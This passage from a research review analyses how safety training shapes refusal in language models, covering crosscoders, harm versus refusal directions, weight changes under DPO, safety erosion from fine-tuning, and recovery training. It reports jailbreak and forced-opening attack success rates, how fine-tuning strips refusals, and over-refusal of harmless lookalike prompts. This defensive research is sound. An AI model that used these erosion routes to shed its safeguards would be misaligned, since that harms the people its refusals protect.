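A refusal direction summarises many concepts in one vector. To compare concepts separately, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes both models' activity using one list of features. On a given piece of text, each feature has a single level of activity but two vectors, one for each model:

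base model's activity ≈ sum of (feature's activity × its base vector)

chat model's activity ≈ sum of (feature's activity × its chat vector)

If a feature's base and chat vectors are about equally long, both models use it. If the base vector has shrunk to zero, the feature looks "chat-only", and earlier researchers took such features to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Many of them were artefacts of the crosscoder's training. To keep the description simple, the original method adds a penalty for each active feature:

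penalty = feature's activity × (length of base vector + length of chat vector)

The penalty can erase a weak but real base vector. Suppose a feature has an activity of one, its true vectors have lengths 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and training minimises the squared error plus the penalty. The best length is 0.5 less than the true length, but never below zero. The learned chat vector therefore has length 2.5 and the learned base vector has length zero, even though the base model represents the concept.

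The penalty also allows the crosscoder to represent a shared concept twice, with one feature that exists only in the chat model and another that exists only in the base model. This is because two such features add no more to the penalty than a single shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, the researchers calculated what multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature's chat vector best fits the base model's activity, then did the same for the chat model. If the base model's result is near zero relative to the chat model's, the feature is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original method failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and does not penalise the length of vectors. It found fewer chat-only features, and most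 of them passed.

Several of the features that passed relate to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to unethical content based on stereotypes but stayed inactive on a request about making a weapon. Others respond when a user states something false or asks about the model's own experiences. Chat training evidently does more than strengthen a single general refusal signal.

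To test how much such features matter, the team added the features' chat vectors to the base model's activity, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Near the start of a response, adding all the crosscoder's features reduced the divergence by 78%. Among the top 3,176 features, the more chat-specific half reduced it by 50% and the other half by only 6%. Over full responses, all the features together reduced it by 59%, and the part of the chat model's activity that the crosscoder failed to describe contained at least as much useful information. The test used general conversations, so these percentages do not measure refusal specifically.

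About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the formatting tokens that separate a user's message from the reply. Replacing the base model's activity with the chat model's at these tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of the difference between the two models therefore appears at the tokens between the request and the answer.

It is still unclear whether the surviving features are new. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot separate a concept learned in chat training from an older one that has become active on different text. If a base model has a concept of danger and chat training makes it active on the formatting tokens after a harmful request, it may show up in the crosscoder as a new feature. They also studied only the middle layers of small models, so a feature that looks new there could still derive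 from older ones in earlier layers.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suggest how training might assemble a refusal from existing parts. They infer that pretraining supplied the features for particular dangers and that fine-tuning connected them to the general group of features for harmful requests.

If refusal is assembled in this way, a model should be able to recognise harm and still not refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded activity at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the reply. At each position, they calculated one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared the exceptions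 with these averages:

score = cosine with refused harmful average − cosine with answered harmless average

At the end of the request, the model's activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered had positive scores there, and harmless requests that it refused had negative scores. At the last formatting token, the signs reversed because the activity now reflected whether the model would refuse.

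An intervention supports the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal directions. The team asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, so the correct answer was no. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the model towards answering yes, but it still answered no when the refusal direction was added. If both directions represented harmfulness, both should have moved the answer towards yes.

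Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harm. This helps explain why a little fine-tuning can undo safety training, since the fine-tuning only needs to break the link between recognising harm and refusing. They also found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more alike, which fits the idea that many separate harms lead to one common response. They studied only chat models, though, so their results do not show how much of the harmfulness signal comes from pretraining.

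Harm and refusal are also represented separately in newer models with quite different designs. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Its harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages they tested. But the change in activity that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to this direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

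Adding the harm direction once affected refusal words, but the effect died out before the output. Adding it again for every token the model generated turned 65% of previously harmful answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction. Recognising harm can therefore cause refusal in this model, but the effect builds up over the response.

They also found that attention in the last layer worked against refusal. Halving its output turned 54% of harmful answers into refusals and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This effect resembles that of the continuation heads Deng and colleagues described. The study again included no base model for comparison.

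Models do not always refuse in response to harm itself. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found nearly separate directions for harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them. Of the four models it examined, only two seemed to base refusals on harm specifically. A third responded to moral content more broadly, and the evidence for the fourth was unclear.

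Refusal may also draw on a more general ability to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model could not answer, using prompts matched in topic and wording. In six aligned models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 where they were most alike. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly.

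This overlap could mean that safety training built on claims of incapacity like LLaMA 1's. A base model has seen many people say that they do not know something or cannot do it, and safety training could have taught it to decline in the same way when it recognises harm. But the researchers studied aligned models, and post-training teaches both kinds of refusal, so post-training might equally have created the overlap.

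Base and aligned models may also share a representation of who is speaking. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant character to a single direction in a model's activity, which appears to encode properties of the Assistant and of the character archetypes it draws on. Some prompts and some natural conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end of this direction. The selection view requires this kind of representation. On that view, moving away from the Assistant could weaken the refusal signal and make a refusal less likely even if the harmfulness signal remained, because a different character would respond differently to the same facts.

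### From representation to answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines the gap between what a model represents and what it answers, using questions unrelated to refusal. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions, and compared each model's answers with those of simple classifiers that read its internal activity.

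The measure was d′, which is zero for a judge at chance and negative for one that tends to rank the texts in the wrong order. On summaries of textbook chapters, the classifiers had a median d′ of 3.70, almost the highest value the test could give. The models' own answers often scored near zero or below, so they did not correctly use the information the models had. On newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B scored −0.36 before post-training and −1.01 afterwards.

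Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, though the decline was slight in two of the six model families and individual results depended considerably on the wording of the question. Post-training improved answers about negated statements, such as that a city is not in a certain country. Classifiers could distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers until they were post-trained.

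Post-training can either repair or damage the link between a representation and an answer. Laubrock located the change by combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, and by copying internal states between checkpoints. In two models with checkpoints from each stage, supervised fine-tuning had changed the authorship judgements, mainly through weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, activity at the question and answer positions carried the difference, and activity on the text itself no longer did. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal in a similar place, after the request. But since the early layers were involved, a change in how a model uses its representations need not be confined to the last step before the output.

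In a final experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. Adding the judgements improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made its answers about short chat messages systematically wrong. The model had learned to use features that distinguish AI-written from human-written news, and in the chats those features indicated the opposite author.

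Safety training could go wrong in the same way. If it ties refusal to a feature the base model already represents, and that feature is correlated with harm only in the training examples, the model will refuse the wrong requests elsewhere.

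## What safety training changes in the weights

Every difference between an aligned model and its base model comes from the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a developer publishes both versions, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. Interpreting the result is harder, because the size of a change in a weight poorly predicts its effect on what the model writes.

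### Toxic components that stay in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of this kind. It used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, a small base model, to write less toxic text. This behaviour is simpler than refusal because the model only has to choose different words.

Researchers trained a classifier on a model's residual stream to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these neurons raised the scores of swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, subtracting one of these neurons' output vectors from the residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

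DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the network, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Small changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons, which made those neurons less active. Lee and colleagues call this an offset that bypasses the toxic neurons. When they made seven of those neurons ten times as sensitive, the score went back up to 0.458.

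Most of the output vectors in the layers just before the toxic neurons had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They still contribute to the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given text, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activity, which reverses the direction of what it adds to the stream. Suppose 50,000 neurons each have an activity of −0.1, and each output vector moves by −0.001 along some direction. Each neuron then adds only 0.0001 in that direction, but together they add 5. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty spreads the change out like this because it discourages large departures from the original model.

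In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They confirmed that DPO makes small changes throughout the network, but found that the toxic neurons matter much less than the first study suggested. They measured this by keeping each model's original weights and setting chosen neurons to the average activity they had after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

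| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that came to favour toxicity less | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of the reduction in toxicity from direct preference optimization (DPO) in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. DPO evidently doesn't work mainly by reducing their activation, although making a few toxic neurons more sensitive can bring toxicity back. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed it more. Both effects are large in total, and the reduction in toxicity is the difference between them.

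The third row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because Yang and colleagues chose those neurons for having moved in the right direction. In a better test, which used no information from the trained model, they changed the activity of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, raising it where a neuron's vector opposed toxicity and lowering it where the vector favoured toxicity. In Llama this lowered the score to 0.241, the same as DPO, but also somewhat reduced the quality of the text.

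Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked", which fits their results. They also conclude that small disruptions anywhere in the model could expose those capabilities, which doesn't follow. If 10,000 changes of one unit all have the same sign, they add up to 10,000, but if their signs are random, they typically add up to only about 100. A change spread over the whole network may therefore be hard to undo by accident, even if coordinated changes could undo it easily.

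At least for toxic text, these studies support one condition of the opposition view, that a mechanism learned in pretraining survives later training and still works when reactivated.

### A small change that acts on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied something closer to refusal. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language in which each input pairs an operation with material to apply it to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training then taught the models to give an empty answer to unsafe combinations.

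Let W be a matrix of feed-forward weights before safety training, ΔW the change that training makes to it, and a the layer's input. Afterwards the matrix produces

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

Jain and colleagues found that ΔW was small and had almost no effect on safe inputs but a larger one on unsafe inputs. Its output was mostly in directions that W hardly used. For example, if W writes only to the first of two coordinates, a safe input and an unsafe one might both produce (3, 0) before training. After training, the safe input still produces (3, 0), but the unsafe one produces (3, 2), and later layers can respond to the second coordinate. The 3 remains, so training has added to the old computation without replacing it. The opposition view requires the old computation to survive in this way, although nothing in this layer counteracts the old output.

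To test whether ΔW caused the models' behaviour, the team multiplied ΔW by a factor α. Raising α from zero to one increasingly separated safe and unsafe inputs. With the weakest training method, raising α above one made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed similar patterns on 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. But for these models, the team compared the chat version with the base version, so ΔW also includes the changes from instruction training.

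In the artificial language, successful jailbreaks produced activity so similar to that of safe inputs that ΔW, the weight change from safety training, had little effect on them. This can't fully explain jailbreaks of real chat models, because Zhao, Huang and colleagues later found the harmfulness signal intact in some successful ones.

Jain and colleagues focused on feed-forward weights. That was probably a reasonable choice for Llama-2, where Zhou, Yu and colleagues found that restoring the base model's attention weights barely affected safety.

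### Qwen2.5 before and after

Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen2.5-7B. They compared its weights with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and counted only changes above a chosen threshold. All of these changes were in the attention weights, and none were in the 50 feed-forward neurons that their method had linked to refusal. Yet the refusal gap rose from about 4 to about 16. They infer that the neurons already existed in the base model and that post-training changed attention so that it sends them a stronger signal.

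A gap of 4 makes a typical refusing first word about 55 times as likely as a typical complying one, and a gap of 16 makes it about 9 million times as likely. The base model's gap may not be entirely due to caution, because the refusing words include "I", which can begin many kinds of reply. The attention changes may also have little to do with refusal, because the comparison covers all of post-training, including training in chat and problem solving.

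The threshold is the main weakness, because many small weight changes can add up to a large effect. If a neuron reads 4,000 values, each of size one, and training moves each of its weights by 0.001 with signs that match the values, the neuron's input changes by 4. None of these weight changes would exceed a threshold of 0.01, but a single change of 0.02 would, even though it changes the input by only 0.02. The toxicity studies show that preference training produces many tiny, coordinated changes, so the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5 may have contributed a good deal without any single weight change exceeding the threshold.

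Exchanging whole groups of weights avoids this problem because it includes small changes along with large ones. Researchers could put the attention weights from Qwen2.5 Instruct into the Qwen2.5 base model and measure how much of the 12-point rise appears. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether Qwen2.5 differs from Llama-2 or only appears to because of the threshold.

### Moving layers between models

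In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) tried to find the important layers by replacing the activations, but not the weights, of one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B with those from its aligned version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Chaudhury then measured how strongly the hybrid preferred the better of two answers. The middle layers had the largest effect, with a peak around layer 8 of 16, while early and late layers had little. At layer 9, four directions in the activations reproduced almost the whole effect.

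This experiment was small, with 80 pairs of answers and one pair of models with a billion parameters each, and its results are difficult to interpret. Activity in a middle layer carries the results of every earlier layer, so a large effect there doesn't mean that training changed the weights there. Activity from the preferred answer raised the score and activity from the rejected answer lowered it, but this could happen simply because the activity contains information about the text it came from. The answers varied in helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the result isn't specifically about refusal.

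Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.001 or 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences suggest that the two versions are almost interchangeable on this test, but they are too small to show which layers matter.

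The same study illustrates why the size of a weight change can mislead. When the team fine-tuned models on a new task, the attention weights in the last layers changed most. But when they trained only one part of the network, the middle layers generally gave better results than the last ones. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning and did not measure refusal.

### A pull back towards pretraining

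A little further training, even on harmless material, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "elasticity", a tendency of language models to return to the distribution they learned in pretraining.

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and a small saving per token can outweigh a much larger one if the dataset is big enough. Saving 0.01 bits on each of 10 trillion pretraining tokens saves 100 billion bits, while saving a whole bit on each of a billion alignment tokens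 saves only 1 billion.

Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller set of new data. They prove that, as the amount of new data grows,

change in compression of D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × change in compression of D₁

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large, the new data disturb the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and the size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring.

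The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the paper lists as its main theoretical limitation. A bigger problem for explaining erosion is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, while real training goes through them one after another. Because the theorem has no term for the order, it can't separate the effect of having little alignment data from the effect of training on other data afterwards.

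The first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards its pretrained state than away from it. Three checkpoints were saved during supervised fine-tuning. Later checkpoints were then trained on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. On the safety data the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for one pair of Llama-2 13B checkpoints. The two directions also used different target texts, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints wrote text that is easier to predict.

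In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, or of positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster during the second round of training and ended up worse. The team calls this rebound. It was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which applies the theory to individual training examples, describes rebound as a force that pulls a model back towards its pretrained state and gets stronger the further the model has moved from it.

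Simple overwriting would not explain why training on more safe examples leads to a less safe model in the end. A pull towards pretraining could explain it, but there are other possibilities. Longer training on safe examples might sharpen the model's internal distinction between safe and unsafe answers, which a few unsafe examples could then reverse. The experiments measured only safety and sentiment, so they do not show that the models as a whole were returning to their pretrained distribution.

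### Curvature and the collapse of refusals

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how training on an unrelated task can erode safety without assuming any pull back toward pretrained behavior. If a model has a billion weights and its safety is sensitive to changes in only 100 directions, a random update would have about one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Training on an unrelated task should therefore be harmless, which makes the erosion puzzling.

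Real updates aren't random, and their direction changes as training proceeds. Let g be the gradient of the new task at the start and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does not affect safety. The second term may still have a component in those directions, because the curvature of the new task bends the path. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows as t², and the damage to safety grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which would look like a sudden failure after apparent stability.

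Lee and Yang found changes throughout the network, but safety might still depend on only a few sensitive directions in the space of weights. A single direction can involve every weight a little, so safety could depend on very few directions and still involve many neurons.

Springer and colleagues' proof covers only early training and holds only under certain conditions, although they call the loss of safety inevitable. One condition is that the curvature bends the path towards the sensitive directions, which they did not measure because it would take too much computation for models of this size. For simplicity, they also assume that the aligned model already meets its safety objective perfectly, though they argue that weaker assumptions would be enough.

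In their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, they did find that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They then scored how far fine-tuning on each of seven datasets had moved the weights along those directions. When they updated all the weights, the score separated the most damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, with one exception. The score did not work well with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. These results support the idea that movement in sensitive directions damages safety, but they don't test the fourth-power law.

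### Thin, or only recent

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, a preference for positive film reviews collapsed in much the same way as safety. This favours the explanation that further training simply overwrites whatever a model learned recently, in which case other habits from post-training should fade as easily as refusal. If refusal were instead a thin layer over the tendency to continue text, eroding it should uncover that tendency. The geometric theory also extends beyond safety, to any skill that depends on a few sharp directions, regardless of when the model learned it.

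Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without removing other behavior it learned in post-training. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model still answered requests, which it had also learned to do in post-training. It had therefore become a compliant assistant rather than reverting to the base model.

The harmful examples were answers to requests, so they would have strengthened the habit of answering while they weakened the habit of refusing. A fairer comparison would train a model to refuse and to follow an unrelated, harmless rule, using equal numbers of examples, and then continue training it on ordinary text that involves neither. If refusal faded faster than the rule, having been learned recently would not fully explain its weakness. If both faded equally, the fading would be a general effect of fine-tuning and poor evidence that safety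 training is unusually thin.

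## Whether thinness depends on the training method

Safety training might be thin because of how language models work. If so, no change to the training should make it deep. Or it might be thin because of the examples developers usually train on, and then different examples should help. Teaching a model to recover from a bad start is the most direct test, because it changes the examples and leaves the rest of the training mostly unchanged.

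### Learning to recover

Qi and colleagues tried this in 2024. Meta had not published its safety training, so the researchers could not repeat it with different data. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further, using 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, the model learned to produce an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, the response began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learned to refuse from that point on. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's original answers.

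This training extended the divergence from the base model to later tokens and also made the model more resistant to several attacks. After a forced opening of 40 tokens, the model gave a harmful answer in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. Attacks that did not force the opening also worked less well. Adversarial text in the prompt succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests instead of 65.6%, and sampling under varied settings succeeded on 11.3% of HEx-PHI requests instead of 54.9%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety, even though the training reached further into the response.

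Any extra safety training might have produced some of this improvement. Lyu and colleagues provide the missing control. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data in different ways: on plain refusals, on recovering from harmful openings, or on recovering from a turn towards compliance anywhere in a refusal. In the version that covered the whole response, they compared 32 random points in each refusal by calculating

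margin = average log probability of the harmful continuation − average log probability of the likeliest refusal

They then trained the model to refuse at the point with the largest margin, where it was most likely to continue. The table shows how often each copy continued harmfully.

| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | After a disturbance partway through a refusal | After a harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
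| Plain refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Recovery from openings | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Recovery from any point | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, and longer passages caused more failures. Lyu and colleagues appear to count failures more loosely than Qi and colleagues, so the rows are better compared with each other than with Qi and colleagues' results. Training on more plain refusals did not teach the model to recover after a harmful passage. This fits the theorem about shallow alignment, which assumes that the model already gives the later training text a probability close to 1. The model gives a sudden refusal after harmful text a low probability, so training on such refusals can change the model a lot.

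Recovery still weakened as the harmful text grew longer. Both kinds of recovery training used 50-token passages, and failure rates were roughly two to five times as high at 100 tokens as at 25. With 100 tokens of harmful text, the model trained to recover from any point failed 5.9% of the time when the text interrupted a refusal and 21.2% when it opened the response. An interrupted refusal is already partly written, so some of the model's success there could come from continuing the earlier text.

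The advantage after a disturbance partway through a response also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. After harmful openings, though, Gemma did worse when trained on disturbances at random points than when trained on openings alone, failing 13.8% to 29.2% of the time compared with 7.1% to 22.6%.

These results show that safety training can reach past the opening of a response. They also count against a strict selection view. Ordinary text rarely contains a speaker who breaks off mid-sentence to refuse, and Qi and colleagues describe their own examples as incoherent, so the model is unlikely to have picked out a character it often met in pretraining. However, 256 harmful requests were enough, which suggests that training mostly connected an existing recognition of harm to refusal at new points in the response. Neither team examined the models' internals to test this.

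### The effect of stock refusals

Training data also affect how much a model's safety depends on the first few words of its response. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the responses to the harmful requests. Depending on the version of the data, these responses contained a stock refusal, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

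| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% | 80% |

The lookalikes are harmless questions that contain alarming words. Models trained on explanations alone answered far more of them but were slightly less safe, complying with 6% of a second set of harmful requests, up from 2%. Moving the stock refusal from the beginning of the explanation to the end raised the share of lookalikes answered from 39% to 60%.

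The problem also appeared without refusing words. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with the same polite phrase, the share of lookalikes answered fell from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening lets the model make the whole decision at its first token, and an alarming word in the request may be the easiest cue for that decision. To test this, they added stock refusals only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless requests containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while other versions of the model stayed at 88% or above. The effect was less specific for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were tied to a different word.

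So one cause of shallow refusal is that the people who write the training data habitually use a stock phrase in refusals. Removing the phrase may not help a model recover from a harmful opening, and these experiments did not test whether it does.

### Three training methods compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it has no reference model to limit how far training moves the model.

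In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate on 2,000 adversarial requests, and the second is the share of 250 harmless lookalikes that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
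| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success in every model, but differences in training data may explain part of that result. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched, but they trained the supervised versions on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They trained ORPO on a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from the safety data, because it needs pairs of answers.

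To find each model's refusal circuit, meaning the components that refusal depends on, they copied activity from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones. They measured the result with a version of the refusal gap that compares only the likeliest refusing and complying words:

effect = (gap after copying − gap on harmful request) / (gap on harmless request − gap on harmful request)

Suppose the gap is 6 on a harmful request and −4 on a harmless one. If copying one head's activity lowers the gap to 3, the effect is 0.3, and the head normally supports refusal. If copying raises the gap to 9, the effect is −0.3, and the head normally works against refusal.

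In Llama, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after supervised training (−0.33). With reasoning, a late feed-forward layer dominated (+0.90), while ORPO spread the influence across feed-forward layers. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects after supervised training and ORPO, between 0.24 and 0.47. Five of these effects add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap. With reasoning, Gemma's effects were much more uneven. In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated with every method.

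Both the starting model and the training therefore matter. The Llama head worked against refusal after all three methods, though less strongly with reasoning (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). These versions share a base model, so the head may have acquired this role in pretraining, as the opposition view predicts. Measuring the head's effect in the base model would show whether it did, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report that result.

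They also found that supervised training and ORPO produced refusal directions more like each other than like the direction from training with reasoning. They infer that training with reasoning creates a distinct pathway. But a model trained to reason first may instead decide later whether to refuse, in which case measurements at the start of its response would capture an earlier stage of the same process.

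Different circuits are also weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they seem. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracks Llama-3-8B during supervised safety training and reports that refusal circuits exist in the base model and gradually change in composition. It also finds that a single checkpoint can contain several circuits that each support refusal. Two searches might therefore find different circuits even if both training methods had produced the same mechanism. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, their rankings of Gemma's components were rather unstable after supervised training and ORPO.

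They conclude that no method met three conditions at once:

1. Refusal does not depend too heavily on one type of component.
2. Steering the model towards refusal leaves its general ability intact.
3. Small, local changes can correct its safety behaviour.

For the second condition, they added the refusal direction to the residual stream and tested the models on 200 MMLU questions. The supervised Llama model's accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. Guessing would get about 25% of these four-option questions right, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers, which makes the score poor evidence about its knowledge. Gemma's accuracy stayed nearly constant under similar steering.

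For the third condition, they steered single attention heads. The Llama model began repeating itself. The supervised Gemma model gave almost as many harmful answers as before, and steering the ORPO version made its false refusals worse. They did not steer individual feed-forward layers, although those mattered most in several of the models. Steering whole layers worked better. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, it cut attack success by 18.8 points where the refusal direction was largest, but by only 5.8 points where copying activity had the largest effect.

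The first and third conditions conflict almost by definition, since editing one component has little effect when many others do the same job. The failure to meet all three is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose them. It still shows that a thicker mechanism, meaning one spread over more components, also has drawbacks. The tests used complete prompts rather than forced openings, so they don't show which method's effect extends furthest into a response.

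### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to recognise harm, but that recognition may not affect its answer. In the poorly aligned models that Yin and colleagues studied, it often did not. Their classifier's predicted chance of refusal was about as high as in related well-aligned models until just before the answer, when it suddenly dropped. They call this drop the "refusal cliff", and it was larger in deeper layers.

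The classifier may not measure an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained it on 256 examples, which were either refusals of harmful requests or ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. They also trained it only on the final token of each text and applied it to every part. However, if the cliff came only from the measurement, its near-absence in better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking would be surprising.

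Yin and colleagues removed much of the problem by fine-tuning two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on only 700 examples, chosen from about 40,000 because they showed the largest drop.

| JailbreakBench attack success | Llama-based model, 8B | Qwen-based model, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| After 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| After the full set | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The smaller set also lowered scores on a difficult knowledge test less. The other selections in the comparison were 8 to 31 times as large, and none was a random set of 700, so it is unclear how much the selection helped. Still, if so few examples can restore refusal, the models probably already had most of what refusal requires.

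In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes its assessment and a one-word decision before its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when the decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless, and a reply follows, so no judge has to assess the reply.

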